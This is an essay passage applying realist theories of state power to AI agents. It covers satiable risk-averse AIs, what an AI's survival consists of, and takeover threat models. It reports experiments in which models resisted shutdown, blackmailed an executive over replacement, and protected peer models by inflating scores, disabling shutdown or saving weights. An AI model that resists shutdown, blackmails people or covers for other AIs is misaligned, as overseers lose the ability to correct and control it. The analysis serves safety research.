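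A wish to protect something for ever is harder to accommodate. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that builds defences against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Suppose the AI gets 1 point if the car stays red for the next 1,000 years and nothing otherwise. If it leaves others alone, there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone repaints the car. The car then has only about a 37% chance of staying red throughout, so the AI should bid for dominance if the bid has a higher chance of lasting success. This is the earlier model of survival over a long horizon, with the car staying red instead of the agent staying alive. Bounded utility doesn't remove the danger, because the danger comes from how long the goal must stay fulfilled.

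Thornley gives a partial answer in comments on a related problem. An AI can often "bank" its payments by using them in a way that no later catastrophe can undo. If its goal is to create paperclips, the ones it makes today count even if someone melts them tomorrow. If it wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000, it can try launching some into space. Thornley thinks almost all goals allow something like this, and that it is enough if part of what an AI wants can be banked.

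Both kinds of realism treat survival as a state's primary goal, but an agent can never permanently secure its survival. If it values each year of life for its own sake, though, it keeps the value of the years it has already lived. An AI that wants to have painted a car red can be permanently satisfied, but one that wants the car to stay red, or wants to keep existing, will always have something to defend.

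All these calculations assume that a bid for power is risky, but it might not be for an AI as far ahead as the one Carlsmith describes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the danger from such an AI to the danger humans pose to chimpanzees. Most people have nothing against chimpanzees, and many try to protect them, but people still destroy their habitat for land and wood. An AI could likewise use up the Earth on its way to resources elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, while Thornley and MacAskill are mainly concerned with AIs that could still fail, so the two pairs disagree less than they seem to.

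They disagree more about whether training could produce an AI that is content with a little. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares call their argument about adding up goals a simplification. Their underlying claim is that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and then stopping. They also argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that companies are unlikely to make lazy AIs, because customers don't want them.

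The AI in Thornley and MacAskill's example works as hard as it can to make sure it has at least a few hundred dollars, so it isn't lazy in this way. Reflection wouldn't necessarily change its preferences, because they satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Nobody could exploit it with the usual series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off. Thornley and MacAskill also think it could be useful to customers. Most hedge-fund traders are cautious with their own money, but their employers pay them in ways that encourage bolder bets with the fund's money, and developers could pay an AI in a similar way.

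Researchers do not yet know whether training would instil such preferences. Thornley and MacAskill report early experiments in which language models learned risk aversion from small gambles and substantially, though imperfectly, applied it to astronomically large ones. These results are encouraging, but nobody can safely train or test a model on a real opportunity to take over the world.

### Would a satisfied AI still be afraid?

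Paying a satiable AI reduces what it could gain by expanding, but it may still fear losing what it has. This fear is extreme if its utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), which has an upper limit but no lower limit. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and w is the number of blue minus the number of red. Two thousand red paperclips would give it a utility of about −485 million. It would turn down a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of getting those red ones.

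Thornley and MacAskill argue that such an AI, unlike Mearsheimer's states, usually wouldn't seize power to prevent catastrophes, because softening a catastrophe is worth almost as much to it as preventing one. They add an independent 20% risk of 2,000 red paperclips to the $394 example, with each dollar buying one blue paperclip. A successful rebellion would remove the risk, so rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of one softened by the 394 blue paperclips the AI has made with its payment.

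Those paperclips reduce the harm by about 98%, because each further loss hurts this AI more than the last. The 10.2% chance of this less harmful catastrophe is therefore about as bad as a 0.2% chance of the full catastrophe. Adding the 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe gives just under 10%, so the AI cooperates, but by a narrow margin.

A similar calculation applies to the fear of an unpredictable future. An AI that ruled the world would no longer have to worry about what humans might do. This worry resembles the one Mearsheimer describes about other states' future intentions. But an AI whose rebellion failed would face the same unpredictable humans without any pay to offset the risk. In Thornley and MacAskill's paperclip example, allowing for any amount of unpredictability raises the necessary payment only from the equivalent of about 392.95 paperclips to 393.18.

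In the comments under their post on the paper, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, criticizes this reasoning, and Thornley replies.

Dai first imagines that a foreign adversary orders the AI to help it take over the world and threatens to destroy the AI's data centres if it refuses. Thornley thinks that even an AI so afraid of loss would not give in, because the developers can threaten to take away its pay, and their threat is more credible. They can watch the AI closely, and they have a record of keeping their promises. The adversary may not be able to tell whether the AI obeyed, and the adversary's message might be a test by the developers.

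Thornley's rule is that the AI should compare how much its choice affects the chance of the threatened attack with how much it affects the chance that its pay will soften the attack. In an invented example, the adversary attacks 40% of the time if the AI refuses and 20% if it obeys. If the AI refuses, its pay fails to soften the attack 10% of the time. If it obeys, the developers will probably find out and stop paying, so the pay fails to soften the attack 90% of the time. Refusing then gives a 4% chance of an unsoftened catastrophe and obeying gives 18%, so the AI should refuse.

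Dai replies that some threats are too terrible for any payment to offset. His example is an adversary that launches a million red paperclips into space and then starts a nuclear war. The AI's protection then fails whatever the AI does, and obeying cuts its risk from 40% to 20%. A threat could work even if the AI barely believed it, as long as obeying made the attack less likely. Thornley answers that developers could pay AIs extra for reporting threats, or make smaller threats of their own. He isn't sure that developers would find such threats ethically acceptable.

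Developers can counter bribes more easily than threats. If a satiable AI sees a 51% chance of receiving $394 from them and at most a 50% chance of being paid by an outsider, it will refuse the outsider, even if the outsider offers the whole universe. Such an AI may therefore be hard to recruit with promises of plunder but easier with fear.

Dai also objects that the AI can't rely on the developers to protect its wealth. Once an AI has a reasonable amount, keeping it matters more than earning a little more pay. But the developers could fail to protect it at any time through error, institutional decay or a change in politics. This risk accumulates for as long as the AI stays, whereas it risks being caught escaping only once. Dai argues that the AI will eventually prefer to provide its own security, perhaps with the help of other AIs. He compares the arrangement to making a scientist work by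 holding an object of great sentimental value and threatening to destroy it.

Thornley accepts that the risk accumulates but says such an AI would act as if it were short-sighted. However much it has, it wants roughly $400 more and cares very little about getting more than that. At $10 a day, it would have the next $400 in 40 days. If the developers had a 1% chance of failing to pay it each year, it would be about 99.9% likely to get the money, so an escape attempt with a 5% chance of failure would be riskier than waiting. He compares the AI to a person who earns a billion dollars a year and loses the job only if caught undermining the employer.

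This is a good answer if the AI can't later lose what it earns. But if it needs its possessions to last for 500 years, and any failure by the developers would destroy them, the same 1% annual risk leaves it with less than a 1% chance of success if it stays. A 95% chance of escaping to lasting safety would then be very attractive. So an easily satisfied AI may plan centuries ahead to protect its wealth, even if it doesn't plan far ahead to acquire more.

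Dai's last argument concerns a war in which either the AI or its enemy will win everything. A few extra resources are almost worthless to the AI while it is sure to lose, but very valuable once it has a realistic chance of winning. Suppose the AI has almost no chance of winning with 30% of all resources, a 2% chance with 40%, a 50% chance with half and a 98% chance with 60%. If it has 40%, it should accept an even bet that leaves it with either 30% or 50%, because this raises its chance of winning from 2% to about 25%. If it has 60%, it should refuse an even bet between 50% and 70%, which would lower its chance from 98% to about 75%. So even an AI that wants only to avoid defeat should gamble when it is behind, though it should avoid risk when it is ahead.

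Thornley agrees that this follows if winning is the only way to reduce the chance of an unsoftened catastrophe. But he thinks that such wars are unlikely, and that even a fairly small chance of softening the catastrophe with resources would make the AI cautious again. In the example, if 40% of the resources were enough to build a shelter that the enemy couldn't destroy, the AI would have good reason to build it and refuse the bet.

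Neither Dai nor Thornley mentions realism, but their disagreement repeats much of the dispute between offensive and defensive realists. Dai's AI has a protector it cannot fully trust, faces dangers that accumulate over time, and may find that only victory makes it safe. Mearsheimer's great powers seek dominance for similar reasons. Thornley's AI resembles one of Waltz's states, since it can get most of the available security with relatively little, and reaching for more would endanger what it has. In both disputes, the case for restraint depends on whether an agent can protect what it values without dominating everyone else.

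Waltz's states stop seeking more power because others would resist. Thornley's AI has that reason too, and it would also gain very little from having more, which need not be true of states. This makes restraint more likely as long as partial safety is possible. But in a war that only one side could survive, an AI that would otherwise be satisfied with $394 might still take desperate risks to win.

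## Would an agent that can be copied fear for its survival?

Waltz and Mearsheimer both assume that states put survival first. Survival is fairly easy to define for a state, because it has one territory and one government, and an enemy that destroys both has destroyed the state. An AI agent might be running in a thousand places at once, with backups of its weights in ten more, so whether it would fear an attack depends on what it needs to preserve.

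### What would have to survive?

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, list five things that a model's "I" might refer to: its weights, one running instance, its family of related models, its goal, or its stable preferences. They point out that deleting a stored version would destroy the agent if its "I" is the weights, shrink it if its "I" is the family, and leave it unharmed if its "I" is the goal, as long as the goal persists.

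Suppose B is an AI that wants to cure diseases. A thousand instances of it are running, and several sites store its weights. B's developer also keeps last year's version, and another company's AI, C, has the same goal. The table shows the effects of three attacks by A.

| What A does | The running instances | The weights | The family | The goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all thousand instances but leaves the stored weights alone | Destroyed | Unharmed | Unharmed | Delayed |
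| Also deletes every copy of the weights | Destroyed | Destroyed | Reduced | Delayed |
| Lets the instances finish their work, but retrains B, last year's version and C to want something else | Unharmed | Destroyed | Unharmed | Destroyed |

A could therefore threaten B's existence without realising it. If A thinks of B as a family of models, A will see retraining B as a routine update, but B may see it as death. Realists worry that states can't tell whether a rival's boats are for patrol or attack. AIs might also not know which of their own actions a rival would consider an attack.

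Bostrom's 2012 argument for instrumental convergence supports the last column. He argued that an agent needs to survive only to serve its goal, which another agent with the same goal could do instead. He concluded that keeping its goals intact is in a sense more fundamental for such an agent than surviving, and that software which can copy itself or move to new hardware need not care much about any particular copy. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical of the wider thesis, but he also finds that rational agents lean toward preserving their desires, even if those desires are random.

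On this account, an agent values its survival only for the difference it makes to its goals. If B would cure 100 diseases and its replacement would cure 98, replacing B would lose two cures. If the replacement had other goals and would cure none, all 100 would be lost. If it would cure 105, B should welcome being replaced. Such an agent could accept shutdown calmly but try very hard to prevent retraining, which could change its goals. Even so, Bostrom noted that an agent might change its own goals to become more trustworthy, for example by coming to value keeping its promises and letting others check that it does.

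### Can training change what a model protects?

Real models may not reason like Bostrom's agents. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open-weight models on each of the five ideas of itself separately, producing 25 variants. For each idea, they used 1,200 short exchanges about what "I" refers to and when it ends. They excluded anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement, so the exchanges contained no instruction to protect anything.

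The variants became protective anyway. In one test, a maintainer proposed to end one feature of the model's deployment, and the model had to approve or refuse. Variants that had learned they were their weights refused to let the maintainer delete the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Variants that had learned they were a running instance refused to let the maintainer terminate it 52 points more often. The increase was only 8 points for variants that had learned they were their goal. Resistance to ending the other features fell more often than it rose, so the training had mostly redirected the models' resistance.

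The variants also differed in how they regarded copies of themselves. Hao and Ho told each model about an identical deployment running elsewhere. The original models called it "me" less than 1% of the time, the weights variants 70% of the time, and the instance variants never. When the maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to a substitute, the weights variants approved in 74% of cases if the substitute was identical and 18% if it was unrelated. The instance variants approved in only 11% of cases with an identical substitute and 5% with an unrelated one, presumably because their own process would end either way.

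Models that were willing to lose one copy were also more likely to approve making new ones. Hao and Ho offered the models a duplicate of themselves that would not help with the task. The original models approved 15% of the time, but the variants that could exist in several places at once (all except the instance variants) approved 42% to 53% of the time. Copies need computing power, so agents like these might compete for it even if they felt safe and had no ambitious goal.

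The models answered hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do with real servers. But they suggest that developers can influence what an AI treats as its survival, whereas both kinds of realism take the meaning of survival as given.

### Do today's models resist shutdown?

The best-known evidence comes from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When asked to comply with shutdown, o3 resisted 2% of the time and GPT-5 never did,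 but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team propose a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. They argue that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. In a similar set-up, they counted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it accepted shutdown at once. It did so in 7% of runs when told nothing about shutdown in advance, 84% when warned that it must comply, and all 1,000 runs when told clearly that shutdown took priority.

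Gemini was then told that, in addition to its machine being shut down, it would be deleted and replaced by a newer model. An agent that feared for its survival should have resisted more, but Gemini again complied every time. It also complied every time when the order came after it had finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions.

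This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those three models, but weaker evidence about Grok 4, which the team did not test and which was the most resistant model in Palisade's study. The models may also have detected that nothing was really at stake, since Gemini often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Thorstad adds that no model in Palisade's study was doing anything harmful, so we can learn little from the results about an AI whose shutdown would prevent a catastrophe.

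In the discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one participant distinguishes a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task from one that tries to preserve itself in every setting, and finds only the first in the data. Another replies that this is worrying enough, because each new instance with a goal can work out that shutdown would get in the way, even if it has no lasting identity to protect. This is Bostrom's argument again, and it fits the finding that the models complied once their work was done. If the argument is right, a model would resist shutdown only for about as long as its task lasts, whereas a state tries to survive indefinitely.

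An experiment by Anthropic fits less well. Models read fictional emails revealing that a company planned to replace them and that the executive responsible was having an affair, and many resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's report, quoted in the same discussion, says most models still did this when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have exactly the same goals. An agent that cared only about its goal should have accepted being replaced. Some models doubted that the replacement's goals were really the same, which would give even a goal-driven agent a reason to resist. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical.

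Google DeepMind later found that such behaviour came largely from prompts stressing how important the goal was, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a report in Fortune. Without that language, the risk dropped to almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result, but the findings may differ because the teams used different models and scenarios. On balance, the evidence that models resist shutdown to finish a task is much stronger than the evidence that they value their own existence.

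### Why would a model protect another model?

In experiments that Kahn describes, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, found that AI models protected other models from shutdown. They put seven leading models in a fictional company, where each had to assess another model or manage its files. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. A model that resisted shutdown only to finish its own work would have no obvious reason to protect another model.

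All seven models protected their peers at significant rates, though nobody asked them to. Some inflated a peer's scores, and some interfered with its shutdown or saved its weights. In 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the task openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. The models protected even uncooperative peers, though less strongly.

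The presence of a peer also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when a peer was present and 1% when it was alone. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Flash were shut down.

Song says her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task, so goal-heavy wording doesn't obviously explain the behavior. Her team suggests the models may have been playing a role, imitating patterns in their training data, or applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm. They may also have a real motive to preserve other models. The researchers have not yet tested whether models would do the same to save a human employee's job. If they would, an overly broad idea of harm would become a more plausible explanation, and solidarity among AIs a less plausible one.

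The study doesn't contradict Mearsheimer's theory that states would let a competitor perish if that made them safer, because none of these peers was a rival. But it does suggest that an AI may care about the survival of other agents as well as its own. If so, a threat to one agent might also alarm others with which the threatener had no quarrel.

### Backups and the fear of a first strike

If B mainly wants to preserve its weights, backups could relieve much of its fear. Suppose an attack by A has an 80% chance of destroying each backup, independently of the others. With three backups, B has a 49% chance of keeping at least one. With ten, the chance is 89%, and with twenty, about 99%. B then has less reason to strike first out of fear, and A has less to gain from a surprise attack.

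It is doubtful that the backups would fail independently. If there is a 30% chance that a single flaw would let A into every site, B's chance of survival cannot exceed 70%, however many backups it makes. Copies on different hardware, in different countries and disconnected from any network would help more than extra copies with the same cloud provider.

Someone other than the agent can also keep its backup. According to Kahn, Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the model should behave, that it will try to preserve the weights of models it has retired, and will look for ways to do so even if the company ceases to operate. No state can offer another anything like this. If a model cared about its weights and believed the promise, it would have less to fear from its developer.

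But a backup preserves an agent without preserving its power. If A captures all of B's data centres, B's weights may survive on a disk, but B can do nothing until someone runs them. That might satisfy an agent that only wants its weights to exist, but it would do little for one that wants to cure diseases, because nobody may ever run it again. Such an agent would still have to worry about A's relative power, so backups alone would not make it a restrained security seeker.

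### Expendable copies and the cost of war

Copying could also make war easier to wage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examines a future with emulations, software models of human brains detailed enough to do human work. He expects competition to favour groups of copies whose members readily sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker at its most productive moment, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start a fresh one. Copies that cared about their own survival would instead try to escape.

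Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely in a surprise attack, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. If the attackers are individuals who care about themselves, each faces a 90% chance of death, and the attack is a disaster. A group of expendable copies could use the spoils of war to rebuild on new hardware, and for them the losses would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs". If the group doubled every three weeks, a pace Shulman considers possible for an economy of emulations, it would grow back from a tenth of its former size in just over three doublings, or about ten weeks.

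Nuclear deterrence relies on the fear that Shulman removes in this example. But his attacker has only one enemy. If a third power, C, stayed out of the war, the winner would spend those ten weeks with as little as a tenth of its old strength while C kept all of its own. Losing relative power is therefore just as dangerous for an agent with expendable copies, even if the losses are less painful.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that copies could accept being temporary. In his book *The Age of Em*, most emulations are copies that end after one short task. On a view that Shulman traces to Hanson, deleting a copy and restoring last night's version may be no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that copies would need to be devoted to a group to accept ending. They could agree before their creation to the terms on which they will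 end, relying otherwise on ordinary contracts and property rights.

Hanson also doubts that loyalty among copies would extend very far. Values are closely shared within a brain or a small team but much less so within a nation, and copies that do different jobs will adapt in different ways. Shulman proposes repeatedly replacing copies with the same saved version before they drift. Hanson replies that this would hold back innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what separate copies have learned into one mind.

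Even weak loyalty could produce a lot of self-sacrifice, though. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill contrast instances that value a payment to another instance as much as a payment to themselves with instances that don't value it at all. The same contrast can apply to survival. If an instance values each other instance's survival at 1% of its own, it should give itself up to save more than 100 of them. If an attack threatened a thousand copies, many would therefore be willing to sacrifice themselves to protect the rest.

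Selfish copies that expect to end soon may be reckless too. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stop receiving rewards or penalties once they run out of resources. In its example, an AI assistant has 10 points left and one answer to give. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average of 7. An extreme answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an average of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so its own averages are 8 and 9, and it gives the extreme answer. The person it works for bears the rest of any loss. If the assistant had more answers to give, it would have a reason to avoid running out of points, which can make it more cautious.

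Expendable copies could also help keep the peace. Letting B inspect A's weights would reassure B but might expose A's weaknesses. Shulman suggests joint monitoring teams of copies from both sides, which would work inside a sealed program and send out only short, public messages. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would erase what they had learned, so they could check A thoroughly without taking its secrets back to B. This works only if the inspectors don't mind losing their memories.

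### Which threats would still deter?

If agent A threatens to delete one of agent B's thousand instances, the effect depends on how much the instances care about each other. If they value one another as much as themselves, they would lose only a thousandth of what they have, and B could ignore the threat. If the threatened instance cares only about itself, it would lose everything, and might betray the other 999 to survive. Selfish copies would therefore be easier for a rival to deter or recruit than loyal ones.

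Threatening every copy of B's weights is more serious, but A would have to be able to find every backup and convince B that it can. B's best response is to hide more backups, which makes B safer without making A less safe, provided B can't use them to launch an attack.

Threats to B's goal work no matter how many copies of B exist. If B wants to cure diseases, A could threaten to destroy its laboratories and research. But the more an AI cares about people, the more a threat to its goal becomes a threat to harm people. An adversary might take human hostages to deter a benevolent AI, but would only have to threaten paperclips to deter an AI that wanted paperclips. A would also have to know what B valued, and if it guessed wrong, it could end up relying on a threat that B didn't care about.

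### Would agents that didn't mind shutdown still compete?

Developers might try to remove the concern for survival, but this is difficult because most goals give an agent some preference about whether it continues. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Thorstad questions one of these conditions, that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working and still respect a request to stop.

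Thornley's own solution gives up a different condition, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives of the agent) of the same length. The agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either is, and chooses between them at random. This is coherent, just as a person may have no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

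Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, such an agent would ignore how likely it is to live for any particular length of time. It would behave roughly like a person who was certain that nothing they did could affect when they died. In the hypothetical example below, an agent wants paperclips and will run for either one year or two.

| Option | Paperclips if it runs one year | Paperclips if it runs two years | Chance of running two years | Average |
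|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Pay for protection against shutdown | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |
| Seize B's factory | 14 | 30 | 50% | 22 |

An ordinary agent would choose protection over doing nothing, because 18 is more than 15. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. Protection would leave it with one fewer paperclip at either length, so it does nothing. Thornley and his co-authors have trained simple agents to behave like this and found that the method worked well, though Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

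Thornley's agent would still seize B's factory if it could, since that yields more paperclips whether it runs for one year or two. It could also have reason to defend its paperclips against B, and to make copies of itself if more copies meant more paperclips. In the terms used for states, an agent that doesn't fear its own death can still be greedy and can still fear for what it owns.

It would also be easy to attack. Thornley designed the proposal so that humans could switch their agents off, but the agent would be indifferent no matter who switched it off. If B tried to delete it, the agent would give up nothing merely to survive, so its owners would have to protect it. In a contest between AIs, its owners might be tempted to use agents that would protect themselves.

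## Would other AIs unite against one that tries to dominate?

In Waltz's theory, states hold back because they expect others to resist. The same expectation could restrain even an AI that is greedy or doesn't mind being shut down, but only if other AIs really would resist, and soon enough to succeed.

### How can others respond to a rising power?

Suppose five AIs, A to E, each control a fifth of the world's computing power, and A begins to seize computers from the others. B can strengthen its own defences, which realists call internal balancing, or ally with C, D and E, which they call external balancing. It can also leave the others to resist A (buck-passing) or join A (bandwagoning).

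Waltz expected states to unite against the strongest one because it threatens all the others. If B helps the strongest state, A, defeat C, D and E, nobody will be left to help B against A. "As nature abhors a vacuum, so international politics abhors unbalanced power," he wrote, in a line quoted in Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019).

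Stephen Walt, another defensive realist, amended this in the 1980s. He argued that states balance against threats, and that the threat a state poses depends on its power, how close it is, its ability to attack and how aggressive it seems. According to MIT's *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025), Britain in 1939 saw Nazi Germany as very threatening and the United States as a potential ally. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), Walt writes that nobody should be surprised by the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats.

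Mearsheimer thinks great powers facing an aggressor choose between balancing against it and buck-passing, which means leaving another state to confront it. He expects them to avoid bandwagoning, or joining the aggressor, because that would let it grow stronger. Buck-passing is tempting because a state that does it avoids the losses of fighting and may end up stronger than both the aggressor and whoever fought it. But if every state passes the buck, the aggressor can defeat its rivals one at a time.

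Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argue that states pass the buck when their leaders think defence has the advantage over attack. (This is Jack Snyder, not the Snyder who reviewed Mearsheimer's book.) In the 1930s leaders thought it did, so Britain and France each expected others to hold out against Germany and left the fighting to them. Before 1914 leaders thought attack had the advantage and an ally might fall within weeks, so each state felt it had to follow its allies into war at once. Christensen and Snyder call this chain-ganging, after prisoners chained together, and think both beliefs about attack and defence were mistaken. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the theory of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War is not an example of it.

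If Christensen and Snyder are right about buck-passing, strong defences protect each AI but also make the others slower to help it. If defences were weak, the others would help sooner, but a small attack could then turn into a general war.

Randall Schweller, who complained of Waltz's status-quo bias, thinks bandwagoning is much more common than Waltz and Walt suggest. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), he argues that states balance to keep what they have but usually bandwagon to gain something. After Napoleon defeated the Russian army in 1807, he offered Tsar Alexander I new territory in return for an alliance, and Alexander quickly accepted. Bavaria and Baden had already joined Napoleon and grown at the expense of smaller German states. Schweller calls such partners jackals, after the animals that follow a lion to share its kill. Each victory attracts more of them, so success can lead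 to further success instead of the failure Waltz predicted.

Whether A meets resistance depends partly on what the other AIs want. Restrained security seekers have reason to oppose A, while greedy agents may see an opportunity to gain by helping it. The easiest to recruit would be a greedy AI whose goal could be fully satisfied but hadn't been, since A could win its help by offering very little.

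### How often has balancing prevented dominance?

Most theories of balancing come from the history of modern Europe, where every attempt at lasting domination failed. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and its companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), examine cases outside modern Europe. The book's eight case studies include Assyria's wars in the ancient Middle East, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

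The book tests two claims: that states usually respond to a potential hegemon by balancing, and that balancing usually keeps several great powers in existence. An action counts as balancing only if it aims to check the potential hegemon. A state that joins the hegemon against a local rival is therefore bandwagoning, even if it fears the rival more. Kaufman and his co-editors looked at how states behaved as well as who won, because states might have balanced and still lost.

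One power came to dominate in case after case. The book also draws on a larger survey of more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years, in which balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common. An Oxford University Press article reports that Europe was exceptional in never having a single dominant power. It gives China as the most spectacular contrast, saying that the region never returned to a struggle between several states after unification in 221 BC. That overlooks long periods of division, such as the Three Kingdoms, but unified empires did repeatedly re-emerge.

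These findings are strong evidence against Waltz's claim that balancing has worked in every century we can contemplate. They are weaker evidence that a bid for dominance is a good gamble, because a successful empire can last much longer than a failed bid. Suppose nine bids in ten fail, each failure takes 20 years, and each success produces an empire that lasts 200 years. Ten bids then produce 180 years of failed attempts and 200 years of empire, so the system is unbalanced more than half the time even though most bids fail. The poor record of the European bids is therefore compatible with the frequency of empires. For AIs, how long dominance lasts may matter as much as how often bids succeed.

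The choice of cases may also overrepresent successful conquest. Assyria, Rome and China are famous partly because they conquered their neighbours, and Mearsheimer's great powers similarly included some unusually aggressive ones. The survey of forty systems reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it measures how common each kind of system was by counting decades. One long-lived empire can therefore count for more than many short struggles in which balancing succeeded.

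Other scholars have tried to narrow the theory. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) finds that over the past five centuries European states often formed coalitions against the leading land power but did so much less against the leading sea power. Coalitions against the sea power became rarer and smaller as its dominance grew, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson think this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets, not their rivals' territory. By analogy, an AI that grew by selling useful services might provoke much less resistance than one that seized data centres, even if it ended up just as powerful.

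In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that it is not the normal condition of international politics. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he allows that a weak version of the theory might survive if it separated Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about outcomes. States would then have reasons to balance, but often would not balance enough. More recently, in a working paper on international disputes from 1816 to 2014, Ruggiero estimates that countries tend to bandwagon. He also finds that economic ties discourage third parties from joining wars, which keeps wars smaller but leads to more attacks.

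The weak version is enough to make an aggressor hesitate, but Waltz's conclusion that a sensible state should usually stop well short of dominance also requires that resistance be likely to succeed.

### Why might nobody act?

Stopping an aggressor is a collective good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they helped. Kaufman and colleagues note that states can therefore be expected to do too little of it. The simplest version of the problem is the volunteer's dilemma, in which one defender is enough to stop the aggressor.

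Suppose that n AIs would each gain 1 if one of them stopped A, the AI trying to dominate. Any of them could do it alone but would lose 0.2 by acting, so an AI that acts gets 0.8 for certain. Suppose also that each AI independently holds back with probability q. An AI that holds back gets 1 unless all n − 1 others hold back too, so on average it gets 1 − q^(n−1).

In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each of the n AIs holds back with the same probability q, and none can do better by changing its own probability. Acting and holding back must therefore be equally good. This requires q^(n−1) = 0.2, so q = 0.2^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or 0.2^(n/(n−1)).

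| Number of possible defenders | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Adding defenders makes A safer, because each one relies more on the others to act. But the chance that nobody acts never exceeds 20%, however many defenders there are. If a defender lost half as much by acting as it gained from A being stopped, the chance would be 25% with two defenders and 46% with ten.

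The game also has equilibria in which one particular AI always acts. If everyone expects B to stop A, the others hold back and B does best by acting. Among states, geography often determines who acts. Kaufman and colleagues explain that an aggressor's neighbours have the most to lose and can fight from prepared defences, while distant states must pay to move their forces. Stronger states are also more likely to balance against an aggressor, because their efforts make more difference. AIs connected to the same networks may have no obvious neighbours, so even if all of them were in danger, it might not be clear which one should act.

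If stopping A instead takes several defenders, a lone defender loses 0.2 and achieves nothing, so each defender is right to hold back if it expects the others to. This resembles the Stag Hunt. Suppose there are five defenders and all of them must act. B should join only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other four will all join. If their decisions are independent, B must be about 67% confident that each one will join. If there are ten defenders and all are needed, B must be about 84% confident in each.

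A can also bribe defenders. If all five are needed, A has to buy off only one. That defender would gain 0.8 from a successful defence, so it should refuse any smaller bribe if it trusts the other four. If it already expects the defence to fail, it should accept almost any bribe. Spare defenders make bribery harder, because when any five out of ten are enough, A must buy off or frighten at least six. Kaufman and colleagues call these divide-and-conquer tactics, and think they work best just when one state is close to dominance and the others most need to unite.

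### How quickly could the others respond?

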